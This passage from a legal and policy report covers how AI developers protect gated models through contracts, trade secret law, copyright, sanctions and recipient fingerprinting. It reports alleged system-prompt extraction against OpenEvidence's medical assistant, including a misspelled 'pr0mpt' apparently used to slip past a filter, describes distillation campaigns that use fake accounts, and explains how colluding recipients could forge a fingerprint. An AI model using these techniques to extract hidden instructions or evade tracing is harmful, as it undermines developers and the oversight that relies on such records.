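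Companies do sue over negotiated agreements about material that copyright barely protects. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a suit by the legal research company Fastcase against Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Fastcase had licensed its collection of court decisions to Alexi for a stated purpose and forbidden Alexi to publish or distribute it. Fastcase alleged that Alexi later used the collection to train a competing product and showed the decisions to its own customers. Alexi denied breaking the agreement. Nobody owns copyright in US court decisions themselves, so Fastcase's claims depend heavily on the agreement.

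Negotiated contracts still carry risks. The New York appeals court compared Genius's claim with the rights that copyright grants, and a signed promise that only forbids copying could fail the same comparison. A negotiated ban on competing models could still be an unreasonable restraint of trade. Signed agreements are also no better than click-through ones at binding people outside the contract.

### Who has sued since 2024

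When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sued for money or an injunction under such terms. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant that answers medical questions, did so against three competitors in 2025.

The first suit is close to a gating case because OpenEvidence restricted its service to medical use. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of posing as a healthcare provider in Pensacola, Florida, to gain access. Pathway then allegedly sent dozens of prompts designed to expose how the product worked. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also claimed breach of contract. Pathway Medical (2025) replied that OpenEvidence had not stated a valid claim under its terms of use.

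The court did not resolve that dispute. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped its suit against Pathway to pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity has gone furthest. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that the defendants admitted to sending queries about the assistant's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. After Doximity argued that anyone could have asked the same questions, OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims. It kept the contract claim, which had survived a motion to dismiss by the spring of 2026. This means the judge thought OpenEvidence could win if it proved its allegations, which it has not yet done.

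Steptoe describes a third suit, against Veracity Health, that was closer to a distillation case. OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity had asked its assistant more than 600 carefully chosen questions and used the answers to build an imitation. OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not for theft of trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the companies settled that autumn. The terms are not public.

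These suits weaken but do not refute the argument that developers don't sue because they expect to lose. No court is publicly known to have awarded a developer damages for breaking AI terms of use. Troutman (2025) notes that breaking terms of service may support a contract claim but, according to several courts, does not by itself make reverse engineering improper under trade secret law. OpenEvidence's case therefore depends heavily on its contract.

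As of early December 2026, the largest developers appear to have brought no such suit, even though they complain of breaches on a huge scale. In a September 2026 cybersecurity advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of breaking US developers' terms of use. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Doubts about whether the terms are enforceable may explain the lack of lawsuits, but so may the difficulty of enforcing a US judgment against companies that operate mainly in China, which has no treaty with the United States on enforcing each other's court judgments. OpenEvidence, by contrast, was suing competitors that US courts could easily reach.

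### Bans on reverse engineering

A recipient who downloads ordinary weights can already read them, so a ban on reverse engineering matters more for locked copies and hosted models, where the recipient has to work out what the developer has hidden. Courts in the United States and Europe have treated such bans very differently in older software cases.

*Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) is the best US precedent for developers. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software under a "shrink-wrap" licence, which came inside the packaging and forbade reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, bought the product, reverse engineered it and released a version with similar features. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract. The federal appeals court that handles patent cases upheld the award two to one, holding that a contract can forbid reverse engineering even where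 copyright law would allow it.

The dissenting judge, Timothy Dyk, thought a seller should not be able to remove this freedom by printing a few words on a package, but he accepted that a freely negotiated contract could. All three judges' reasoning therefore supports enforcing a ban that a vetted recipient has negotiated. *Bowers* was appealed from a federal court in Massachusetts, where OpenEvidence is suing Doximity.

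In the European Union, some of these bans have no legal effect. A 2009 directive on computer programs lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it as the licence permits, in order to learn the ideas behind it. Users may also decompile a program, turning its machine code back into something people can read, if they need to in order to make other software work with it. They may not use what they learn to write a substantially similar program. Contract terms that take away these rights are void. This is presumably one reason Google's AlphaGenome terms forbid reverse engineering only where the law allows such a ban.

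The directive may not help someone who receives an AI model. It covers programs, and a file of weights may be data rather than a program. It also gives the right to observe and study a program to someone entitled to use a copy, and a customer using a hosted model never receives one. If the directive does not apply, a European developer might have more freedom to set terms. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database that has no copyright or other special protection may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. This is nearly the opposite of the Genius decision, where the lack of a copyright helped defeat the contract.

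*SAS Institute v. World Programming* shows how the US and European approaches can conflict. SAS, an American company, sells statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming, a British company, wrote a cheaper system that could run programs in that language. World Programming bought copies of an inexpensive learning edition of SAS's software to see how it behaved, and clicked through a licence that banned reverse engineering and commercial use.

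SAS lost to World Programming in Europe but won in North Carolina on the same licence. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright does not protect a program's functions or its language, and that a licensee may study how the program behaves even if the contract forbids it. The English courts then ruled for World Programming. In North Carolina, a jury awarded SAS $26.4 million for breach of contract, fraud and unfair trade practices, and the court tripled this to $79.1 million under state law.

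SAS then asked the High Court in London to enforce the American judgment, and in 2018 the court refused. SAS had already lost its licence claim in England, and enforcing the judgment would have undermined the EU's protection for people who study software. A 1980 British statute also bars courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiplied damages.

The judgment was still enforceable in the United States, where an appeals court in 2020 upheld an order that stopped World Programming from selling its software to new US customers until it paid. A US judgment can therefore be much more effective against a foreign recipient that does business in America than against a foreign university laboratory that does not. A developer could instead require disputes to go to arbitration. More than 170 countries, including China and Britain, have joined a treaty that commits their courts to enforcing foreign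 arbitration awards, though a court can still refuse on public policy grounds.

### Remedies before and after a leak

Some contractual remedies can prevent a leak, while others mainly compensate the developer or deter the recipient.

| Remedy | Before a leak | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and security duties | Can expose careless storage while there is time to fix it | Help to show what went wrong and whether the recipient broke a promise |
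| Ending hosted access | Stops a suspicious recipient at once | Cuts off outsiders who use the recipient's login |
| Ordering deletion of weights | Reduces the number of copies, if the recipient complies | Does not affect outsiders' copies |
| Injunction | Can forbid a planned disclosure, if the developer hears of it | Binds the recipient and those knowingly helping it |
| Damages | Only a threat | Cover losses the developer can prove and the recipient can pay |
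| Fixed damages | A threat whose size the recipient knows | Spare the developer from proving its loss, if the sum is valid |
| Duty to cover the developer's costs | Only a threat | Covers claims that others bring against the developer |

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could be the most useful of these remedies because a court can grant it before the harm occurs. Google's AlphaGenome terms reserve the right to seek one against a "threatened or actual breach" without proving financial loss, but a judge still decides whether to grant it. SAS won its original damages but not an injunction, because the court thought money was enough. A developer whose weights were about to spread irreversibly would have a better case, but it would have to learn of the plan first. Courts can issue emergency orders within days or even hours, but LLaMA's leak became known only when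 the link was already circulating.

Damages are difficult to prove when the developer gives the model away. A US court normally tries to put the developer in the financial position it would have been in if the recipient had kept its promise, and the developer has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty. Mistral could have pointed to fees that customers might have paid for miqu. Meta charged nothing for LLaMA and would have struggled to quantify its loss.

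A clause that fixes the damages in advance would avoid this problem. California courts enforce such clauses between businesses unless the sum was unreasonable when the parties agreed on it. X added one to its terms in 2024, charging $15,000 for every million posts scraped in a day. A developer could similarly fix damages for a leaked copy, but a sum large enough to reflect the loss of a frontier model would far exceed what most laboratories could pay.

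Contract damages also leave out most of the harm that makes some models worth gating. If criminals used a leaked model to attack hospitals, the harm would fall on the hospitals, which are not parties to the agreement. The developer could claim only its own losses, including anything it had to pay if the hospitals sued it.

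## What the law protects when no contract binds the copier

Laws other than contract law can apply to people who never dealt with the developer, but each covers only some ways of copying a model. The table shows who might be liable. It describes US law except in the row on China.

| Body of law | Recipient who leaks the weights | Stranger who downloads them | Competitor who distils the model |
|---|---|---|---|
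| Trade secrets | Liable, if the developer had kept the weights secret | Liable only if they had reason to know of the breach and the weights are still secret | Unsettled |
| Copyright | Liable only if copyright covers weights | Liable only if copyright covers weights | Probably not liable for the student's weights, which are new |
| Unfair competition in China | Untested | Liable, if a business uses the weights in a competing product | Untested |
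| Computer misuse | Usually not liable, because the recipient had permission to download | Usually not liable | Possibly liable for using stolen logins or returning after a ban |
| Proposed sanctions on distillation | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if foreign |

### Weights as trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in US federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The owner must show that the information is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must also prove misappropriation, which means that someone acquired the secret by improper means, or used or disclosed it in breach of a duty. An EU directive of the same year sets a very similar test.

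The weights of a strong model are valuable, and outsiders cannot readily work them out from its answers. But a developer that has given copies to hundreds of people will find it harder to prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose a trade secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it. They can share it with many people who do have that duty without losing it.

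Gating therefore helps a developer in court even if it fails to stop a leak. Application forms, identity checks and download records show that the developer controlled who had the weights, and a confidentiality clause shows that recipients knew they had to keep the weights confidential. Google's ban on sharing AlphaFold 3's weights supports a claim that they are secret, but its looser terms for AlphaGenome would make that claim hard to defend for AlphaGenome's weights. A developer that used Hugging Face's automatic approval would probably have a weak case too.

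Under US law, a duty of confidentiality can arise from the circumstances in which someone received a secret, even without a valid contract. A university that successfully argued that a student's click on "accept" didn't bind it might still owe this duty if its staff knew that the weights were confidential.

A recipient who breaks this duty by posting the weights is liable, but a stranger who downloads them is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the weights came from such a breach. Most people who followed the 4chan link to LLaMA had reason to know. A company that later downloads a renamed and retrained copy from Hugging Face may have no reason to know until the developer warns it.

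Trade secret law also gives developers remedies that contract law may not. A developer that cannot prove a loss can claim the copier's profits or a reasonable royalty instead. If the copying was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, it can order a copy seized without warning the person who holds it. A seizure could stop a leak if the developer learned of it before the recipient posted the file.

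### How publication can end the secret

A developer has little time to get a court order against strangers, because information that becomes generally known is no longer a trade secret. The best-known example is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a California case about the code that scrambled films on DVDs. In October 1999, someone posted a program to unscramble them, and Andrew Bunner was one of many people who republished it. The association, which licensed the scrambling system, sued in December and won a preliminary injunction in January 2000.

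The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an injunction could be compatible with free speech if the code was still a trade secret. In 2004, an appeals court decided that the code probably was not still a secret at the time of the injunction, because the program had already spread too widely for an order against Bunner to protect it. The court added that a posting did not necessarily end a secret if it was too obscure or brief for the relevant people to learn of it.

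On this reasoning, Meta might have obtained an order against the first person to repost LLaMA's weights, but probably not against someone who downloaded them a month later. Mistral would have had an even weaker case over miqu, because the company's chief executive publicly confirmed where the model came from and asked only for attribution. The original leaker remains liable for destroying the secret even after publication, but the developer may have nobody worth suing if the leaker is anonymous or has no money.

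### Reverse engineering and the OpenEvidence suits

Under the US act, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The EU directive allows people to study or take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless a "legally valid duty" prevents them. A recipient's freedom to investigate a model therefore depends largely on whether the contract is enforceable. Someone who rebuilds a model from a published paper, as the makers of Boltz-1 did with AlphaFold 3, does not infringe a trade secret.

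OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical could have clarified how this applies to hosted models. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, wanted "a copy of [OpenEvidence's] full prompt with exemplars", meaning the hidden instructions and the examples in them. In one message, Mullie allegedly asked whether bacitracin belonged to a particular class of antibiotics and then asked the assistant for its "pr0mpt", perhaps misspelled to get past a filter.

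JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that Pathway called sending such messages through a public interface lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence had a possible answer, because it accused Pathway of posing as a healthcare provider, and the act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A court might have had to decide whether a false identity makes otherwise lawful questions improper.

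OpenEvidence withdrew its trade secret suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, so no court ruled on the claim. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes the case as perhaps the most closely watched Massachusetts trade secret suit of 2025. Bloomberg Law notes that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could sue again. In the related suit against Doximity, the defendants also argued that OpenEvidence accused them only of trying to get the prompt, not of succeeding. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim in that suit too, and Steptoe points out that this left open whether coaxing a model to reveal its instructions counts as improper means.

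### Whether distillation can be trade secret theft

Distillation is harder to treat as trade secret theft than leaking weights or extracting a hidden prompt. The developer deliberately gives each answer to the customer, and the student model's weights differ from the teacher's. Steptoe suggests that OpenEvidence may have left trade secret claims out of its suit against Veracity because anyone who uses a model can observe how it behaves.

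Developers have a better argument in *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife sold life insurance data and let the public request individual quotes from its website. A competitor hired someone whose software collected more than 43 million quotes. In 2020, the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could be misappropriation of the underlying database even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding against the competitor. A developer could argue that a distiller does something similar when it uses thousands of fake accounts to collect answers no ordinary customer would need.

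The comparison has limits because Compulife's competitor obtained part of the database, while a distiller obtains only outputs that the weights produce. The developer's case would be stronger if the distiller had used deceptive prompts to extract reasoning steps that the developer normally hides, because those steps are secret and the developer can show what it did to protect them.

A competitor could also learn secrets by hiring people who had access to the model. Elon Musk's company X.AI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees moved there. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the amended complaint in 2026 and did not allow another. She reasoned that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. If a recipient's engineer joined a competitor, the developer would still need evidence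 that the competitor sought or used its secrets.

Use is also hard to prove, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out in discussing the X.AI case. If a competitor uses leaked weights unchanged, an expert can compare the files. If it uses a leaked training recipe or a few million of the model's answers, the evidence may be only in its internal records, which a court might let the developer see if the suit isn't dismissed first.

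The US act applies to a foreign defendant's conduct abroad if something that advanced the misappropriation happened in the United States. A federal appeals court in Chicago used this rule in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) to uphold damages for a Chinese company's worldwide sales, because the company had promoted the products at American trade shows. A developer could argue that queries to its American servers also meet this test, but even if it won, it might be unable to collect damages in China.

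### Copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers model weights. If it did, it would be more useful against copiers who are not bound by a contract, because an owner can enforce copyright against anyone who copies the work, whether or not they knew about a leak, and publishing the work does not end the copyright.

A developer could argue that weights are part of a computer program. US copyright law defines a program as statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result, and the weights help determine what the computer does. Engineers also make many creative choices when they select data, design the network and adjust the training. Copyright already protects compiled software, even though a machine produces the final string of ones and zeros.

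However, a compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, while training calculates numbers that nobody wrote in any form. Engineers who repeat the training with the same choices but a different random starting point get different weights. The cost of training does not earn copyright either, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone is not enough. The EU has a separate right that rewards investment in databases, but it probably does not cover weights, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that money spent creating data, as opposed to collecting or checking it, does not count.

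Even if copyright covered model weights, it would do little against distillation, because the student model's developer does not copy the teacher model's weights and copyright does not protect the teacher's abilities. Copyright law could matter more for locked copies, since US law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. The app around a locked model is normally copyrighted, so breaking the lock may be illegal even if the weights have no copyright.

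Developers can send copyright takedown notices without first proving that copyright covers model weights. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a proper notice is protected from damages for hosting it, so most websites remove the material before the dispute is resolved. The person who posted the file can object, and the website then has to restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the notice sues. A sender who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable, but one who claims copyright in weights in good faith is probably safe because no court has settled whether copyright covers them.

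A copyright takedown notice can gain a developer some time, but as with LLaMA, it can remove links to a torrent and not the file itself. The same law lets a copyright owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the person who posted the file. Trade secret law has no such procedure. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also does not count as an intellectual property law under other federal statutes, so websites probably keep their usual immunity for what users post.

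A patent would bind competitors even if they developed the same method independently. Steptoe suggests patents for features that outsiders can observe, but warns that US courts reject patents on ordinary machine learning applied to a new field. An applicant also has to publish how the invention works, which could help others rebuild a dangerous capability that the developer is trying to keep from them.

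### The Douyin decision in China

A Beijing court issued the clearest ruling on copied weights, basing it on unfair competition law. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has a special effect that turns a user's photo or video into an animated character. Its makers trained the model on images of real people paired with characters that artists had drawn by hand. Yiruike, which ran the app B612, later launched a similar effect.

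Douyin sued, alleging that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and parameters. The court found the two models' structures and parameters highly similar, including the numbers in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment against Yiruike, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports. Copyright did not protect the model, but Douyin had invested heavily in it and gained a competitive advantage, and Yiruike had used it without permission and against the industry's accepted ethics.

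The ruling did not require a contract between the two companies or proof that the weights were a trade secret. It therefore offers protection where US law leaves a gap. In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court published a list of typical unfair competition cases to guide other courts. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that the list included a case on AI model weights, apparently Douyin's.

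A developer whose leaked weights turned up in a Chinese company's product could cite the Douyin ruling in a Chinese court, where a judgment would be easier to enforce. The ruling would help less against distillation, because Yiruike lost over model parameters that matched Douyin's, and a distilled model's parameters would not match its teacher's. A court could still decide that using thousands of fake accounts violates business ethics, but the ruling does not settle that question.

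US courts apply a much narrower version of this idea. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a rival's fresh reports, although nobody owned the facts in them. Later courts have largely confined the rule to time-sensitive news, because a broader one would conflict with federal copyright law.

### Computer misuse

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids using a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue for some kinds of loss. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. An approved recipient who downloads weights and later posts them is in a similar position, because the download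 was authorised and the posting doesn't involve the developer's computer.

The act is more useful against outsiders who use a hosted model. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a man who had lost his access to a company's database broke the law when his associates used a current employee's password, even with her consent. On that reasoning, borrowing a recipient's login could be a crime if the developer has clearly excluded the borrower. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview may have risked prosecution, though much would depend on how they got in.

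The law covers distillers less clearly. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself. But it found that Power's access was unauthorised because Power kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. A laboratory that opens new accounts after a developer has banned its old ones looks much like Power. A developer that wants to rely on this law should therefore tell the laboratory in writing that it may not return, as well as closing its accounts.

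### The Linwei Ding case

Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, and the most prominent AI prosecution so far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors said Ding began copying files in May 2022, while a Chinese startup was recruiting him. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account over the following year. He also founded an AI company in China and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

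In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, rather than 10, because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's statement, in his application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, that he wanted to help China develop world-class computing power.

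On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because he found the evidence insufficient, but he upheld those for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) adds that Ding must pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

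The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. As of early December 2026, both appeals appear to be pending.

Ding was an employee, not an outside recipient, and he took designs and software rather than a model's weights. The law on trade secret theft applies to outsiders too, but prosecutors must prove that the person who leaked the secret meant it to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who worked for a recipient and sold weights to a competitor would fit that description, but a hobbyist who posted them on 4chan for fun could argue that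 he had no economic purpose.

### Sanctions for trade secret theft

The US government can also punish foreign companies that its courts cannot easily reach. Foley's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thief or the company that benefits is overseas. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, lets the government impose sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets without first winning in court.

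The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, against a Russian broker, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies that had dealt in secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). On 19 October, it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding: his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had invested in it; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

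The October sanctions show how much further this power extends than criminal law. No court had convicted MiraclePlus, and its known connection to the theft was an investment in Ding's company. ABC News reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". The ministry said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

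The government has not publicly used the act against a laboratory for distillation. To do so, it would probably have to treat extracting a model's answers as trade secret theft, which no court has clearly done. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) proposes that Congress settle this by declaring that foreign companies found to have carried out distillation campaigns have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft.

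### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

On 23 April 2026, two months after Anthropic's first public accusations against Chinese laboratories, the White House science office said in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that the government had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the office also promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices with them. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

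NSTM-4 commits the government only to "explore" ways of holding distillers accountable, and creates no penalty itself. IAPS criticises it for not naming the legal powers officials would use, and wanted it to address distillers' access to advanced American chips, including chips they rent in other countries. The government has since shared some information, notably in the September advisory on six Chinese companies. But in a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China were still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

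Two U.S. bills, the House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and the Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, would define the offence of a "model extraction attack" in almost the same words. Such an attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also bypass access controls, use false credentials or break terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and timing of queries, coordination between accounts, and similar evidence.

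Both bills would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers that supply them with accounts. They differ mainly in what happens next:

| | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of attackers | Required | Required |
| Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies | Officials vote on whether to add an attacker | Officials must add the attacker |
| Blocking property and transactions within US reach | The president may order it | The president must order it |
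| Presidential discretion | Can simply decline to impose sanctions | Can waive penalties after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April; apparently no vote by the full House | Apparently no progress since introduction |

Neither bill appears to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them. A more modest bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

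The bills would not address much of the gating problem. They apply only to foreign copiers, so an American recipient who distilled a gated model would face no sanction. They also define a closed model as one whose owner does not willingly share its weights with third parties, so a model like AlphaFold 3, which the developer sends to approved recipients, may not qualify. And they target people who extract capabilities from a model, not people who pass on a file.

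### Arguments over sanctions

Supporters argue that developers cannot deter foreign laboratories alone. Just Security contends that the laboratories gain much from distillation and lose little when a developer closes their accounts, so only a government can impose serious penalties. It also expects the required assessments to show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which the public evidence does not show. Hansen hopes that slowing Chinese competitors would give American companies more time to develop their models safely.

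Supporters of sanctions disagree about how much choice the president should have. Just Security prefers the House bill's optional sanctions, because the president could offer to withhold them if a laboratory stopped copying. But it acknowledges that the US response to Chinese intellectual property theft has often been disappointing, which is a reason to make sanctions compulsory. The BLADE Act seems a reasonable compromise, because its waiver leaves room to negotiate but a president who did not want to act would have to explain why to Congress.

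The House bill's definition of an attack is a more serious problem. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports legislation but objects that the bill relies too heavily on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. Maldonado would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and expressly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development.

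The bills' wording supports this objection. Both cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not just those in China or Russia. A researcher in Toronto who trained a small model on Claude's answers, contrary to Anthropic's terms, could fit the definition even without using a false account. Officials probably would not pursue such a case, but if they formally identified the researcher, the BLADE Act would require them to impose sanctions unless the president issued a waiver.

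Maldonado also worries about the evidence for the public list, which would probably come largely from the accused's competitors. A wrongly listed laboratory might not be able to see the evidence against it. Maldonado proposes that the government publish a summary of its reasons in each case, even if it keeps its sources secret. This would be a small burden on the government and would make the accusations more credible abroad.

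Sanctions would also burden American companies. Just Security reports that industry groups have complained that cloud providers would have to check whether customers were connected to a listed laboratory. Blocking sanctions could create legal problems for the many American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. According to Just Security, the government could reduce the disruption by granting licences and giving companies time to adjust.

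The Entity List's effect on distillation is also uncertain. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, for reasons other than distillation. Anthropic says the company still distilled Claude on a large scale in the summer of 2026, and it released GLM-5.3 soon afterwards. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making American chips harder to get. But it did not stop the company from using resellers' accounts, and a company that has already lost legal access to those chips has less to fear from being listed again.

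## Tracing a leaked copy to its recipient

Contracts, lawsuits and prosecutions work against a leaker only if the developer knows who it is, and nobody has publicly identified the people who leaked Stable Diffusion, LLaMA or miqu. If a developer sends identical files to a thousand recipients, a leaked file could have come from any of them. To narrow down the source, the developer has to make each copy slightly different and record who received which.

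### Proving ownership and identifying a recipient

Researchers use "fingerprint" for two kinds of hidden mark. An ownership fingerprint is the same in every copy and helps a developer show that someone else's model derives from its own. A recipient fingerprint is unique to one copy. *DeepMarks* (2018), an early scheme for neural networks, served both aims by hiding a different string of bits in the weights of each user's copy.

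Much recent work on language models concerns ownership, and some ownership tests don't require the developer to insert a mark. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked a suspect model questions and calculated the probability that the original model assigns to each token of the answers. If the original assigns the answers much higher probabilities than unrelated models do, the suspect probably derives from it. They tested altered versions of six models, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones. When set to wrongly flag 3% of unrelated models, the test caught 54% to 100% of the derived versions, depending on the original. *AWM* has the same purpose but compares the models' weights. In *SoK*, a survey with a benchmark of 149 models, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) still considered the reliability of ownership tests uncertain.

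These tests cannot identify a leaker, because every recipient's copy has the same natural characteristics. Even a perfect match shows only that somebody leaked the developer's model.

### How a recipient fingerprint works

The simplest way to mark a copy so it can be traced to its recipient is to store a serial number alongside the weights, such as the identifier Google puts in each AlphaFold 3 file. A fingerprint hides the number in the model itself. The developer can adjust a few thousand weights by amounts too small to affect the answers noticeably, but it needs the leaked file to read this mark. It can also train each copy to give a set answer to a secret prompt that no ordinary user would type, then check for that answer through a website or app that runs the model, without seeing the weights.

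A third method leaves a statistical trace in ordinary text. Before the model produces each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the developer trains the model to slightly favour the green ones. The developer then counts the green tokens in a suspect model's answers. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and the answers contain L tokens, the strength of the evidence is

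z = (number of green tokens − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 250 green ones. If the developer counts 320, the z-score is 5.1, and unmarked text would score that high about once in six million times. A developer could give each recipient's copy a different key and test the text against every key. With 1,000 keys, the chance that at least one wrong key scores this high is about one in 6,000.

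Whatever the method, the developer creates the mark, records which recipient it belongs to, delivers the copy, and tests any suspect model. The mark can identify an individual only if that person received a separately marked copy. At Monash, where every AlphaFold 3 user needs a personal copy, a mark in a leaked file would identify one person. At Michigan State, which also offers a shared institutional copy, it might identify only the university.

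### Eight recipients and a three-bit code

Suppose a developer has eight recipients and three secret prompts. Each copy gives one of two set answers to each prompt, which the developer records as 0 or 1. Three prompts allow eight combinations, one for each recipient:

| Recipient | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
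| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a leaked copy answers 1, 0, 1, it came from F. But every combination of answers is assigned to a recipient, so one wrong answer would identify the wrong recipient, and an unrelated model would also match someone.

Recipients who compare their copies can cause a worse problem by making the leaked copy match someone else's. B and C both have 0 in the first position, so they see no difference there, but they can see that the other two positions differ and choose either version of each. If they choose 0 for both, the leaked copy matches A's, and if they choose 1 for both, it matches D's. A and H differ in every position, so together they could imitate anyone on the list.

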